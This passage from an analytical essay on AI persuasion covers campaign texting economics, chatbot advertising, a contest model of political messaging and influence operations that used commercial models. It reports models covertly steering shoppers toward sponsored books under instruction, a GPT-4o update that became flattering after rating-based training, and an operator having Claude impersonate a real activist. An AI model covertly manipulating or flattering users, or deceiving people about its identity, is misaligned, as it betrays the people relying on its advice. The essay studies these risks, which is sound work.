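| Conversations | 1.2% of texts | 35,000 |
| Extra supporters straight afterwards | 21 percentage points (Kalla) | 7,350 |
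| Extra supporters 5 to 10 months later | 14% retention (Hackenburg and colleagues) | about 1,000 |

At the 36% to 42% retention that Hackenburg and colleagues measured after one month, the campaign would still have 2,600 to 3,100 of them.

The effect of 21 percentage points comes from American study participants who discussed an economic policy, and the 14% comes from British participants who rated other policies on a 100-point scale. Voters who answer a text while doing something else may pay much less attention than either group. Many of them might also already agree with the campaign, so they could not be converted. If half already agreed, the results would fall by half.

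Twenty-one points is also surprisingly high. If opinions followed a bell curve, an average change of 0.36 standard deviations would move at most about 14 people in a hundred from opposing a policy to supporting it. Many of Kalla's participants may have started close to the line between opposition and support. With an effect of 14 points, the conversations would produce 4,900 extra supporters immediately afterwards. Chen and colleagues' smaller lasting effect of 5 points would leave 1,750 after five weeks.

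Even by the highest of these estimates, a campaign must send about 400 texts to change one answer. A change that lasts until the following year takes nearly 3,000. But at an assumed price of 3 cents each, 3 million texts would cost only $90,000, or about $12 for each person who changes their answer straight afterwards. This excludes software and voter lists, but it suggests that texting in the last few days before a vote could be worth the money even though hardly anyone replies.

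Several thousand votes could decide a close race if they were all in one district, but a firm with many clients would usually spread those votes over many places, and some of its clients might want opposite results. The calculation also leaves out the effect on people who already support a candidate but might not vote. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations can get such people to sign petitions, so a campaign might gain more by reminding its supporters to vote than by arguing with its opponents. Nobody has shown that AI conversations raise turnout by a similar amount, and voting takes more effort than filling in an online form.

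### A small effect on a very large audience

Unlike a campaign, a company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to send 3 million texts to find someone willing to talk. Six leading chatbots together already had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025, according to the cost study by Chen and colleagues.

A provider with 50 million adult users in one country could secretly favour one side of a policy debate. If half of those users already agreed with that side, an effect of 1 percentage point, as in Kalla's experiment, would turn 250,000 of the other 25 million into supporters. That is 34 times as many people as in the texting example, even though the treatment in that example was 21 times as effective per person.

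Retention also matters less to the provider. The effect of a campaign's conversation fades after it ends, whereas the provider can keep influencing people for as long as they use the product. Kalla's figure describes the effect after eight weeks of use, so it presumably includes any fading between mentions of the policy.

The 1 percentage point effect is the weakest assumption in this example. Kalla's result is consistent with hidden persuasion having no effect, but also with an effect of several points, which in a population of 25 million would mean more than a million people. With 3,160 participants, the experiment is large enough to rule out an assistant quietly converting most of its users in two months, but too small to show whether such an assistant could swing a close referendum.

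### Whether attention is the bottleneck

Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that persuasiveness is the "easy" part, that getting people's attention is difficult, and that changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI can't make people listen, although it can win a debate with them. Tadepalli reasons that if AI is better at persuasion than any human, and every campaign and intelligence agency can use it, its effects should be visible by now, but they aren't.

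There are many examples of people refusing to listen to automated persuasion. In 2024, a company called Civox offered Matthew Diemer, a congressional candidate in Ohio, software that used AI to phone voters. DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t* reports that the software called almost 1,000 voters in five minutes, and nearly all of them hung up within seconds of hearing that the caller was an AI. Foreign influence operations had similar trouble in 2026. CNA reports that the research firm Graphika examined three networks of X accounts with links to China and found that most of the attention they received came from within their own circles.

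Some people also object to the approach itself. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out that most studies force people to see the message and never ask whether they consider it legitimate. Their experiment in the United States and Britain examines how people judge such outreach, and they describe penalties both for trying to persuade voters and for using AI to do it. The formula therefore omits a possible effect of a campaign that texts 3 million people to persuade a few thousand, which is that it could annoy many of the others.

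The attention argument is convincing as a description of campaigns in 2026, but there are several reasons to doubt that it will remain true or that it shows AI persuasion to be harmless.

#### Small effects are hard to see

Tadepalli's argument from the lack of visible effects works only if the effects would be visible. To have a good chance of detecting a change of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, a simple experiment needs about 39,000 people in each group. Effects on an election are harder to detect because there is no control group. If chatbots had moved the whole American electorate by 10 points, somebody would surely have noticed, but a change of half a point couldn't be distinguished from the effects of prices, scandals and ordinary campaigning.

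Covert operations are even harder to assess. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that some attempts to influence the midterms may come to light only much later. The warning is fair, but it applies to any election and isn't evidence that such attempts worked.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees that AI probably doesn't yet outperform professionals in the real world, but thinks that people understand its persuasive ability much less well than its ability in mathematics or cybersecurity. Linch counts capturing attention and building relationships as part of that ability. Experiments that pay people to listen can't test either. AI may also be able to learn to win attention, for example by writing thousands of opening messages and keeping those that get replies. If that raised the response rate from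 1.2% to 5%, the 35,000 conversations would become about 150,000 without any improvement in the arguments.

#### Campaigns have only just started

In 2024, only a handful of candidates used AI tools, according to DT Next, and three companies said that campaigns would buy from them only if the public never found out. By October 2026, CBS News was reporting that a growing number of campaigns openly used AI to text voters, though they were still experimenting. Campaigns took some years to learn how to use television and email, and there is no reason to expect their first attempts with chatbots to be their best.

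More adoption mainly increases the number of people reached, not necessarily the share who engage. A voter may find the first AI text novel but treat the thirtieth as spam, so I expect response rates to fall as more campaigns send them, unless the messages become much more useful to recipients.

#### Users who start the conversation

Campaigns struggle to get attention because they have to interrupt people. A user who asks an assistant which candidate would do more about rents is already paying attention, wants to read the answer, and may well ask a second question. The recruitment cost that dominates Chen and colleagues' estimates is zero for conversations like this one.

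Participants in Kalla's experiment also started their own conversations, and the biased chatbot still had little effect. But that result depends on how often they raised one economic policy. In the week before an election, many more people might ask about the candidates, and an answer might have to influence them only until they voted. No published experiment has measured the effect of a biased assistant in that situation.

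A campaign can't easily take advantage of these conversations, because the companies behind assistants like ChatGPT and Gemini control the answers. Getting people's attention is therefore a serious obstacle for an outsider who wants to persuade strangers, but a much smaller one for a provider whose users come back every day with questions.

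## Why companies profit from persuasive AI

The fourth premise in the case for concern is that those who stand to gain from automated persuasion will use it. Whether a company stands to gain depends on who pays for its assistant's advice and on what the company would lose if users stopped trusting the assistant.

### An adviser with another client

Suppose a woman asks an assistant which dishwasher to buy for a small flat. The assistant's provider earns a $5 commission on the one that suits her best and $40 on a slightly larger one. The provider has a conflict of interest, because it makes more money if the assistant gives her worse advice. Sponsored steering occurs if the assistant guides her towards the larger machine because of the higher commission.

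Financial advisers who are paid by commission have the same conflict of interest, and so do search engines that sell advertisements. But a search advertisement is a separate item on the page. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro point out in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) that people can scroll past it, block it or learn to recognise it, although many still struggle to tell which results are advertisements. The advertiser also does not control the wording of the other results.

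When a shopper asks an AI assistant about dishwashers, a single model selects which ones to mention, describes them and answers her questions. It can help a sponsor by describing competitors' machines less favorably, and a label on the sponsored machine would not reveal this. The shopper may also have told the assistant her budget, the size of her kitchen and that her last dishwasher flooded the floor. The assistant needs this information to advise her well, but it is just as useful for a sales pitch.

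### The bookshop experiment

Salvi and colleagues tested how well AI models steer people toward sponsored products. In January and February 2026, they asked 2,012 American adults who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used a search engine, and the others talked to one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b. Software randomly marked a fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average as good as the rest.

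The shop had five versions. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The table shows the average score.

| Version | Treatment of sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search placement | Top of the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
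| Active persuasion | The model had instructions to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | The same, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | The model had instructions to persuade without showing it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, and the search group barely exceeded that. Persuasion nearly tripled the search group's rate, but that form of advertising hardly worked. Real search ads might be more effective because advertisers write their own text. The second and third rows are a better comparison because those two groups used the same models and interface in the same week. Telling the model to persuade raised the share who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points. The five models did not differ significantly.

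The 5.7-point fall with labels was not statistically significant. But the margin of error runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so labels may have helped somewhat.

The models praised almost every sponsored book and wrote 67 more words about it than about the others. Praise was so common that it couldn't explain why some conversations succeeded and others didn't. The best predictors of success were caveats and warnings about the other books, followed by flat descriptions of them. These are only associations, since each model adapted its tactics to the conversation. The models rarely made things up, so most of the steering resembles the city hall bot's one-sided use of facts. An observer can detect this only by comparing what the model writes about every option.

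#### What the participants lost

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had created real conviction. It may also mean that the choice of book didn't matter much to participants. The sponsored book was one of the five closest matches that the chatbot's search tool returned for each request, so a participant who took it probably gave up little.

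The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by 1.2 percentage points in the search group, 3.2 points with chat placement and about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups. A drop of 5 points from roughly 35% means that about one in seven of those who had kept their book now preferred a dollar. People seem to dislike discovering that a chatbot has steered them, though most of those who had kept their book still chose to keep it.

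Nobody in the experiment spent their own money, and each person shopped only once. Someone choosing a mortgage would probably check more carefully, but would also have more to lose. A real sponsor might do better than the random sponsors in the experiment, because it could pay to reach only the people most likely to want its product.

### Advertising in assistants in late 2026

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. They appear to adults on the free tier and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription, but not on the more expensive subscriptions. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches each advertisement to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past responses to advertisements. It labels advertisements, separates them visually from the answer and keeps them away from topics such as health and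 politics. Advertisers see total views and clicks but not users' conversations. OpenAI promises that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers.

OpenAI's ChatGPT advertising business has grown quickly. The Standard's *OpenAI's ad business hits US$1 billion annualized revenue run rate* reports that the American test passed an annualised run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $100 million within six weeks. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) puts the run rate at $1 billion by the end of August, with tens of thousands of advertisers in more than 40 countries. In early December the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said it had reached $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That figure followed Cyber Monday, one of the busiest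 shopping days of the year, so the rate may not last.

OpenAI told investors in April that it expected $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026 and $100 billion by the end of the decade, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026). ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), so $3 billion a year is about $2.50 per user. With the same number of users, $100 billion would be about $83 each. The web analytics firm Similarweb estimates that 26% of ChatGPT's responses carry an advertisement, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*. Even if OpenAI doubled both its users and that share, each advertisement would have to earn about eight times as much as now for revenue to reach $100 billion.

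Some of that could come from richer advertisers, since a bank will pay more for a customer than a seller of enchilada kits will. Marketing Brew's *OpenAI rolls out new visual ad format, measurement tools for ChatGPT ads* reports that OpenAI is letting in more regulated industries and testing several advertisements in one response. The rest would have to come from advertisements that sell more. OpenAI says that most campaigns now pay by the click or use bidding aimed at outcomes such as purchases. It then earns more when an advertisement changes what people do, so it has a financial reason to make advertising persuasive even if it never alters ChatGPT's answers.

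#### From notices to salespeople

At first, ChatGPT's advertisements were notices below its answers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents. A user who clicks on an advertisement can start a conversation with an AI agent that represents the business. In an example from Resident's *OpenAI Is Turning ChatGPT Ads Into Conversations* (2026), someone shopping for a dining table can ask whether it will fit in the room, how many people it seats and how to care for the finish, then follow a link to the shop. OpenAI labels these conversations and keeps them separate from the original chat.

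Digiday's *OpenAI’s new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation* adds that businesses can also publish an unpaid version that uses the same agent. OpenAI builds the agent from the business's instructions and product list, and doesn't let businesses supply their own. Businesses learn the themes of the conversations but can't read transcripts, so a furniture shop, for example, can't check exactly how its agent sells to customers, and neither can anyone else outside OpenAI.

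A Sponsored Agent has a less serious conflict of interest than an assistant that secretly steers shoppers, because its label shows whom it represents. But it appears inside ChatGPT, which people use for impartial advice, and some of them may trust the agent the way they trusted ChatGPT a minute earlier.

Google and Meta already earn most of their money from advertising. Google has placed advertisements in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above some of its search results, since 2024, and in 2025 it announced tests in AI Mode, its conversational search. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the advertisements and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram in most countries. The assistant can therefore make money for Meta without recommending anything, as long as people keep talking to it. Meta also offers businesses an agent to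 deal with their customers, according to IPA's *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*.

### Whether real assistants steer their users

The models in the bookshop experiment steered people because the researchers told them to. The experiment gives no evidence that ChatGPT or any other product has such instructions. Ordinary ChatGPT advertisements, as OpenAI describes them, are most like those in the chat placement version, where 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book, though ChatGPT's appear even further from the answer. A Sponsored Agent is more like persuasion with labels, although it represents only one business and talks only to people who have clicked.

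Outsiders could test OpenAI's promise that answers stay independent of advertising, although it is difficult to verify. Researchers could ask the free tier and an ad-free subscription the same shopping questions, and count how often each recommends an advertiser's brand. If the true rates were 25% and 20%, they would probably detect the difference with about 1,100 questions on each tier. They would also have to rule out the possibility that the difference arose because the two tiers run different models, which they may do.

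Ordinary chat logs are much less useful. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) covers 67 real conversations about something the user might buy. The assistant suggested options or places to buy in 52 of them, but the user wrote anything further about the purchase in only 18. Nobody reported buying anything or giving up. Tannenbaum works for a company that helps brands become more visible in AI answers, and an AI model labelled the conversations without a human check. But the main point doesn't depend on those labels, because a transcript usually ends before the person decides.

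Surveys have a different problem. Tannenbaum cites one from July 2026 in which 57.5% of American AI users said they had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation. The figure could be this high even if people rarely follow chatbots' advice. A person who asks for shopping advice 20 times and follows it 4% of the time has a 56% chance of doing so at least once. The survey also can't show whether people would have bought the same thing anyway.

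Experiments with control groups are only beginning. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Test Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* describes trials that compare regions to see whether ChatGPT's advertisements cause extra sales. One measurement firm reported a significant increase for a single brand, among results that OpenAI chose to share.

Sponsored content can also reach an AI assistant's answers without the brand paying the assistant's provider. According to the IPA, a British advertising trade body, the magazine *Time* creates machine-readable articles for AI systems, and these can include information that brands have paid for. If an assistant uses that information in a recommendation, the "sponsored" label can disappear. Perplexity, an AI search company, has reportedly blocked this content from influencing its models.

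### Replacing sales and fundraising staff

A business that sells no advertising can still profit from persuasive AI by using it for persuasion it already pays people to do. Fifteen minutes of a salesperson's time costs $5 at $20 an hour. Chen and colleagues paid about 5 cents to run a model for one conversation, or about a hundredth as much.

The saving matters most for cheap products. Suppose a human salesperson closes 10 sales in every 100 conversations and a chatbot closes only 6.

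| Profit per sale | Human: profit per conversation after wages | Chatbot: profit per conversation after running costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | $10 − $5 = $5 | $6 − $0.05 = $5.95 |
| $1,000 | $100 − $5 = $95 | $60 − $0.05 = $59.95 |

With these invented figures, the shop should use the chatbot to sell chairs and keep its staff for fitted kitchens. The figures are also based on people being better at selling than the chatbot. In the donation experiment, though, Claude raised about three times as much as professional canvassers. If that result also holds for selling, the chatbot could be the better choice for both products, at least when the customer is happy to type.

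This incentive is easier to defend than sponsored steering, since customers know that a shop's chatbot works for the shop. It could still make persuasion much more common in ordinary shopping. A shop can't afford to have someone argue with every visitor who hesitates over a $15 lamp, but spending 5 cents on a chatbot to do it might be worthwhile.

### Training for approval or time spent

A company can also end up with a persuasive or clingy assistant without intending to. Developers often use people's ratings in post-training, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The episode is among the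 clearest evidence that commercial training can change how a widely used product treats its users, and it shows that users notice flattery when it is crude enough.

Flattery can do harm by confirming a bad idea, and a user who feels admired may be more willing to accept a later recommendation. Flattery by itself isn't automated persuasion, though, because nobody is trying to change the user's mind about anything in particular.

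Time spent works as a reward in a similar way. Suppose a user types "goodnight", and the developer's software compares two possible replies. A plain farewell ends the session, while a question about tomorrow's job interview leads to four more messages. If the reward is based on the number of messages, the question scores higher, and after many such comparisons the model learns to ask a question whenever someone tries to leave. As described earlier, Xiaoice's makers aimed for long conversations.

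How strong this incentive is depends on what the company sells:

- **A companion app** sells company, and people cancel subscriptions they don't use, so it has good reason to keep them talking.
- **An assistant with a flat fee** pays for the computing behind every extra message. It wants people to keep subscribing, but it may lose money on those who never stop typing.
- **An assistant with advertisements** gets another chance to show one with each response. If advertisers pay by the sale, however, a short conversation that ends in a purchase is worth more than a long one that doesn't.

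OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states that the company does not optimise for time spent. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Touts Progress in 19-Week-Old Ad Business* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of advertising, Dave Dugan, as saying that people are "not coming to ChatGPT to scroll". Both statements are plausible for an assistant that people mostly use to get things done. But good intentions didn't prevent the GPT-4o episode, which suggests that a company needs to check what its training rewards in practice.

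### Whether trust restrains companies

There is a serious argument that companies will restrain themselves. People tell an assistant about their finances and marriages because they trust it, and a provider that sold its recommendations would risk losing that trust. According to Digiday, OpenAI has said explicitly that its advertising depends on not breaking trust in ChatGPT. Advertising brought in only about 2.5% of the company's revenue in August 2026, so it would be foolish to endanger the rest, much of which comes from subscribers and businesses that see no advertisements.

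Users can also switch to an assistant without advertisements. Anthropic keeps ads out of its assistant, Claude, and made criticism of OpenAI's decision to run them a central theme of its first Super Bowl campaign, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*.

This argument depends on people noticing when an assistant betrays their trust, and in the bookshop they mostly didn't. Only 14.6% of the concealed persuasion group reported any bias. Even that overstates how much they noticed, because the detection scores imply that about 10% of the chat placement group also reported bias, although their chatbot described every book neutrally. Concealed persuasion therefore made about 5 more people in a hundred suspicious, while getting 14 more in a hundred to choose a sponsored book.

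Those two numbers allow a rough estimate of whether steering is profitable. In the dishwasher example, the provider earns $35 more for each buyer it diverts to the larger machine, so diverting 14 in a hundred gains it $4.90 per conversation. If half of the 5 newly suspicious users in every hundred cancel a Go subscription worth $96 a year, the provider loses $2.40 per conversation, which is less than it gains. Free users bring in perhaps $2.50 a year each from advertisements, so losing the same share of them would cost about 6 cents per conversation. Shoppers would probably be more careful when choosing a dishwasher than a free e-book, which would reduce the gain, but the loss of users who quietly leave one at a time still looks like a weak deterrent.

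Satisfaction surveys might not reveal a problem either. Participants who used a chatbot, including those it had steered, were more satisfied than those who used the search engine. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its advertising test had no effect on its measures of consumer trust. That is some evidence that people tolerate labelled advertisements, but similar measures might also show no effect if the answers were biased.

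Exposure is a much stronger deterrent. An employee could leak the instructions, or a journalist could run the comparison between tiers described above, and the provider might then lose many customers at once. When OpenAI's total run rate was $40 billion, losing a tenth of its revenue would have cost it $4 billion, four times what its advertising was bringing in. A large, closely watched company would be taking a serious risk if it secretly sold its answers, while a small shopping app with no reputation has far less to lose. The risk of losing users' trust also does little to deter persuasion that a company openly announces, such as Sponsored Agents, unless users object to it.

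Competition has a similar weakness. Companies can compete on whether their assistants show advertisements, which anyone can see, but they can't easily compete on whether their answers are unbiased, because customers have no simple way to compare them. The revenue comparison could also change. If advertising did reach $100 billion a year, it would bring in more than twice as much as all of OpenAI's products did in August 2026, and protecting the rest of the business would be a less obvious reason for restraint.

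## Why campaigns and states adopt it when rivals do

A company may win customers by keeping persuasion out of its assistant. A political campaign gains less from restraint, because an election has one winner and the votes the campaign fails to win may go to its opponent. Hackenburg and colleagues describe elections, lobbying and fundraising as contests in which power or money goes to whoever is most persuasive. In such contests, whether it makes sense to use AI depends partly on whether the other side uses it.

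### A model of the contest

The economist Gordon Tullock set out a standard model of contests in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980). His example was firms spending money to win a government favour, such as a licence that only one can have. The model works like a lottery, and in persuasion the tickets are messages. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the messages, so if one side sends x messages and the other sends y, the first wins with probability x / (x + y).

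Suppose that winning is worth $1 million to each side and that a message costs 10 cents. The model then has one stable outcome, in which each side sends 2.5 million messages, spends $250,000 and has a 50% chance of winning. If one side sent 3 million messages instead, its chance would rise to 54.5%. The extra 4.5 points would be worth about $45,000, but the extra messages would cost $50,000.

In general, if the first side sends x messages and the second sends y, one more message raises the first side's chance of winning by about y / (x + y)². With a prize of V and a cost of c per message, the first side keeps buying messages until V × y / (x + y)² = c. When the two sides are alike, x equals y and cx = V/4, so each side spends a quarter of the prize.

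Now suppose that an AI tool halves the cost of a message to 5 cents.

| Who has the tool | Messages (A, B) | Spending per side | A's chance of winning | Expected gain after costs (A, B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither side | 2.5 million, 2.5 million | $250,000 | 50% | $250,000, $250,000 |
| Only A | 4.4 million, 2.2 million | $222,000 | 67% | $444,000, $111,000 |
| Both sides | 5 million, 5 million | $250,000 | 50% | $250,000, $250,000 |

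If only A has the tool, it wins two times in three. If both sides have it, they spend the same and have the same chances as before, but send twice as many messages. This example illustrates the incentives and is not an estimate for any real election, because nobody knows how closely a side's chances follow its share of the messages.

In this example, A gains $194,000 by adopting the tool first, and B then gains $139,000 by following. Each side is better off with the tool whatever the other does. Each would therefore pay up to $139,000 for it, even though both would end up poorer than if neither had bought it. The seller would keep the difference. *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, a Schneier on Security essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, argues that this is true of AI arms races in general, with the seller profiting whichever side pulls ahead.

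### Parties, lobbyists, advertisers and states

Elections between two parties fit the model best, because one side's gain in seats is the other's loss. Lobbying is often similar. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on internet regulation. Broadband providers orchestrated millions of fraudulent comments against regulation, and a 19-year-old college student submitted millions in favour.

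Schneier and Sanders explain that officials have usually found mass comments easy to dismiss because they are so general. AI can make every comment specific and personal, so officials lose a quick way to tell an organised campaign from thousands of people writing on their own. By one 2025 estimate, people already used AI to help write a fifth of public submissions to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator. Officials then need AI to read all the comments. Schneier and Sanders expect any advantage for one side to be temporary, but they also see a benefit in AI helping people with little time make the detailed arguments that regulators take seriously.

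Advertising fits less well, because a coffee brand's advertisement can persuade new people to buy coffee as well as win customers from a rival. Competition between states fits least well. Russia and France may want opposite things from public opinion in a former French colony, but a government that harasses its critics abroad isn't competing with another state. States also can't easily see what their rivals are doing or whether it works, so they may respond to an exaggerated idea of it.

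### Why restraint is costly and hard to verify

In the example, if B refuses to use AI on principle, its chance of winning falls from one half to one third. Few campaign managers would accept that. Ace Parsi, the candidate who texted voters with AI despite disliking it, behaved as the model predicts, although he may have done so only because he was short of staff.

The two sides could agree that neither will use it. But a side that broke the agreement in secret would gain $194,000, so if it had a 10% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to be more than $1.94 million to deter it. Anyone can check a limit on television advertisements by watching television, but it is much harder to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text message, and some users already remove the clues. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user, probably in Russia, who had ChatGPT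 write commentary on African politics. Before a Ghanaian website published one of the articles, someone removed the em-dashes, which many readers associate with AI, and left the text garbled.

An AI company could check its own records if both parties consented. That wouldn't help if either party used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. A party could also keep its promise while its consultants or supporters ignored it.

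Rivals may not want such an agreement. In the model, each does equally well whether both have the tool or neither does. A ban would benefit voters, who would receive 5 million fewer messages, but they have no part in the negotiation. The parties would have a reason to negotiate only if the tool were expensive or if irritated voters punished them both.

Restraint by a single AI company has a similar weakness. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked it to plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. According to OpenAI, the user's other reports described hundreds of staff and the use of Chinese open-weight models.

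### What influence operations have used AI for

The campaign against Takaichi was an influence operation, an organised and usually covert effort to shape opinion. Most of the public evidence on how such operations use AI comes from the companies that supply it. OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules by October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), though that total includes scams and hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI reported seven in 2026: four in its February report, two in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and one in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

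Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six. A one means the content stayed in one community on one platform, and a four means it reached mainstream media. The table shows seven of the operations.

| Operation | Main work done with AI | Audience | Rating | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts, staff contracts | Daily FM broadcasts, local news outlets | 4 | Anthropic |
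| Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader held in Argentina | Short articles, comments | Single-digit reactions on Facebook, but some regional news sites ran articles | 4 (low end) | OpenAI |
| Commentary on African politics by an invented academic | Articles, posts | African news sites; about 3,000 followers for one Facebook page | 4 (low end) | OpenAI |
| Content farm linked to the Russian channel Rybar | Posts, batches of comments | From 57 to over 150,000 views for posts in one batch | 3 (top end) | OpenAI |
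| Promotion of a supposed think tank, from Russia | Social media posts | Few views; 10,000 to 20,000 followers for most of its Telegram channels | 3 (low end) | OpenAI |
| French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Little visible engagement | 2 | Anthropic |
| Chinese posts about American data centres and tariffs | Comments, cartoons | Little or none | 1 | OpenAI |

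AI wrote much of the material for the three operations with a rating of four, but all three reached that rating through a radio station or news sites that already had an audience. In the Rybar case, one prompt produced seven short posts, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The post with the most views came from an account with over 600,000 followers, and the one with the fewest came from an account with 827. This is a problem for the simple contest model, because messages that nobody sees shouldn't count as lottery tickets. A side with a large following has an advantage that its rival can't remove just by writing more.

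Most of these operators also used AI for articles and one-way posts rather than for the long conversations in which it persuades best. The main exception was a network that Anthropic links to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group. Its operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI. Anthropic gives no evidence on whether any of the contacts changed their minds.

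#### Evidence of rivals adopting the same tools

Anthropic also removed the accounts of three Iranian state propaganda operations, whose staff described their work as "soft war" and "cognitive warfare". The Iranian state and one of its main opponents were therefore both using Claude, an American model, against each other. This is close to what the contest model predicts, though Anthropic gives no evidence that either side adopted Claude because the other had.

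The French agency supplied several sides at once, rewriting the same news stories with opposite political slants for different audiences. Anthropic concludes that the agency worked for whoever was paying, but couldn't confirm who the customers were. A Kenyan operator used one template to produce batches of 50 posts, some praising a government minister and others promoting shops.

Using AI to write seems to increase output. In *Generative Propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a news site with ties to Russia before and after it started using AI. After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of topics, and in a survey experiment these were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. In Bangladesh, one operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts and used a script to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories in support of a party that had lost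 power.

Google's reports are mainly about hacking and add less detail. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes hostile groups moving towards "industrial-scale" use of generative models. According to Mitchell's *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (2026), the company said in September that influence operators were among those moving from simple prompts to more autonomous systems.

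#### How the companies know, and what they miss

An AI company can read what its users ask for, so it may find an operation before anything appears in public. Its investigators search social media and news sites for the same text. They also exchange tips. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator after a warning from OpenAI, and the radio operation after one from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project. Some users also reveal who they are. The Iranian operators hid their location with foreign phone numbers and software that disguises an internet connection, but named their institutions in their conversations with Claude.

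The companies know much less about what happens after publication. They can count views and followers, but the counts don't show whether anybody changed their mind, and the views and followers can be fake. Anthropic describes a Turkish firm whose system managed about 1,000 fake accounts in Malaysia and contained a request for a million artificial views for the prime minister. The firm's dashboard recorded millions of views for one official, a figure Anthropic couldn't verify.

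The published cases aren't a random sample either. Anthropic chose its most notable ones, and it stopped several operations before they could build an audience. A careful state agency that ran its own model wouldn't appear in these reports. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has a commercial interest in exposing campaigns against them, though it acknowledges that the Chinese accounts were exploiting concerns Americans already had. There is strong evidence that states and political operators use AI for persuasion, but little evidence of how many people they persuade.

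### Whether the efforts cancel out

Two large parties with similar budgets may well both adopt AI, end up with equal chances again and leave the result unchanged, as in the optimistic reading of the contest model. But this takes time, and the result of an election held while only one side has a good system stands even if the other side later catches up. Some contests also have only one organised side. Broadband companies can coordinate a campaign more easily than millions of their customers can, and the target of 70 fake news sites can't be expected to set up as many in reply.

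The tenth message a voter receives probably matters less than the first, which is another reason for optimism. Tullock's model can include this by raising the two sides' numbers of messages, x and y, to a power r, so that the first side's chance of winning becomes x^r / (x^r + y^r). The smaller r is, the less extra messages help. If only one side's costs halve, it wins 67% of the time when r is 1, but 59% when r is 0.5 and 52% when r is 0.1. Since field experiments often find that campaign messages have very little effect, the lower figures may be closer to the truth.

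A larger fall in costs could make up for this. Even when r is 0.1, a side wins 61% of the time if its messages cost a hundredth as much as its rival's. That could matter where AI replaces paid human conversations, but probably not where the main expense is getting people's attention, as it was when researchers advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms.

The survey experiment by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggests that voters may also punish campaigns for using AI. In the example, a side whose rival already has the tool gains $139,000 by adopting it. A backlash would have to cut its chance of winning by about 14 percentage points to cancel that gain. A scandal could do this in a close race, but an irritating text message probably wouldn't. The threat of a backlash gives campaigns a reason to hide their use of AI. It hardly affects foreign states or anonymous accounts, because they don't stand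 for election.

### Whether the better case wins

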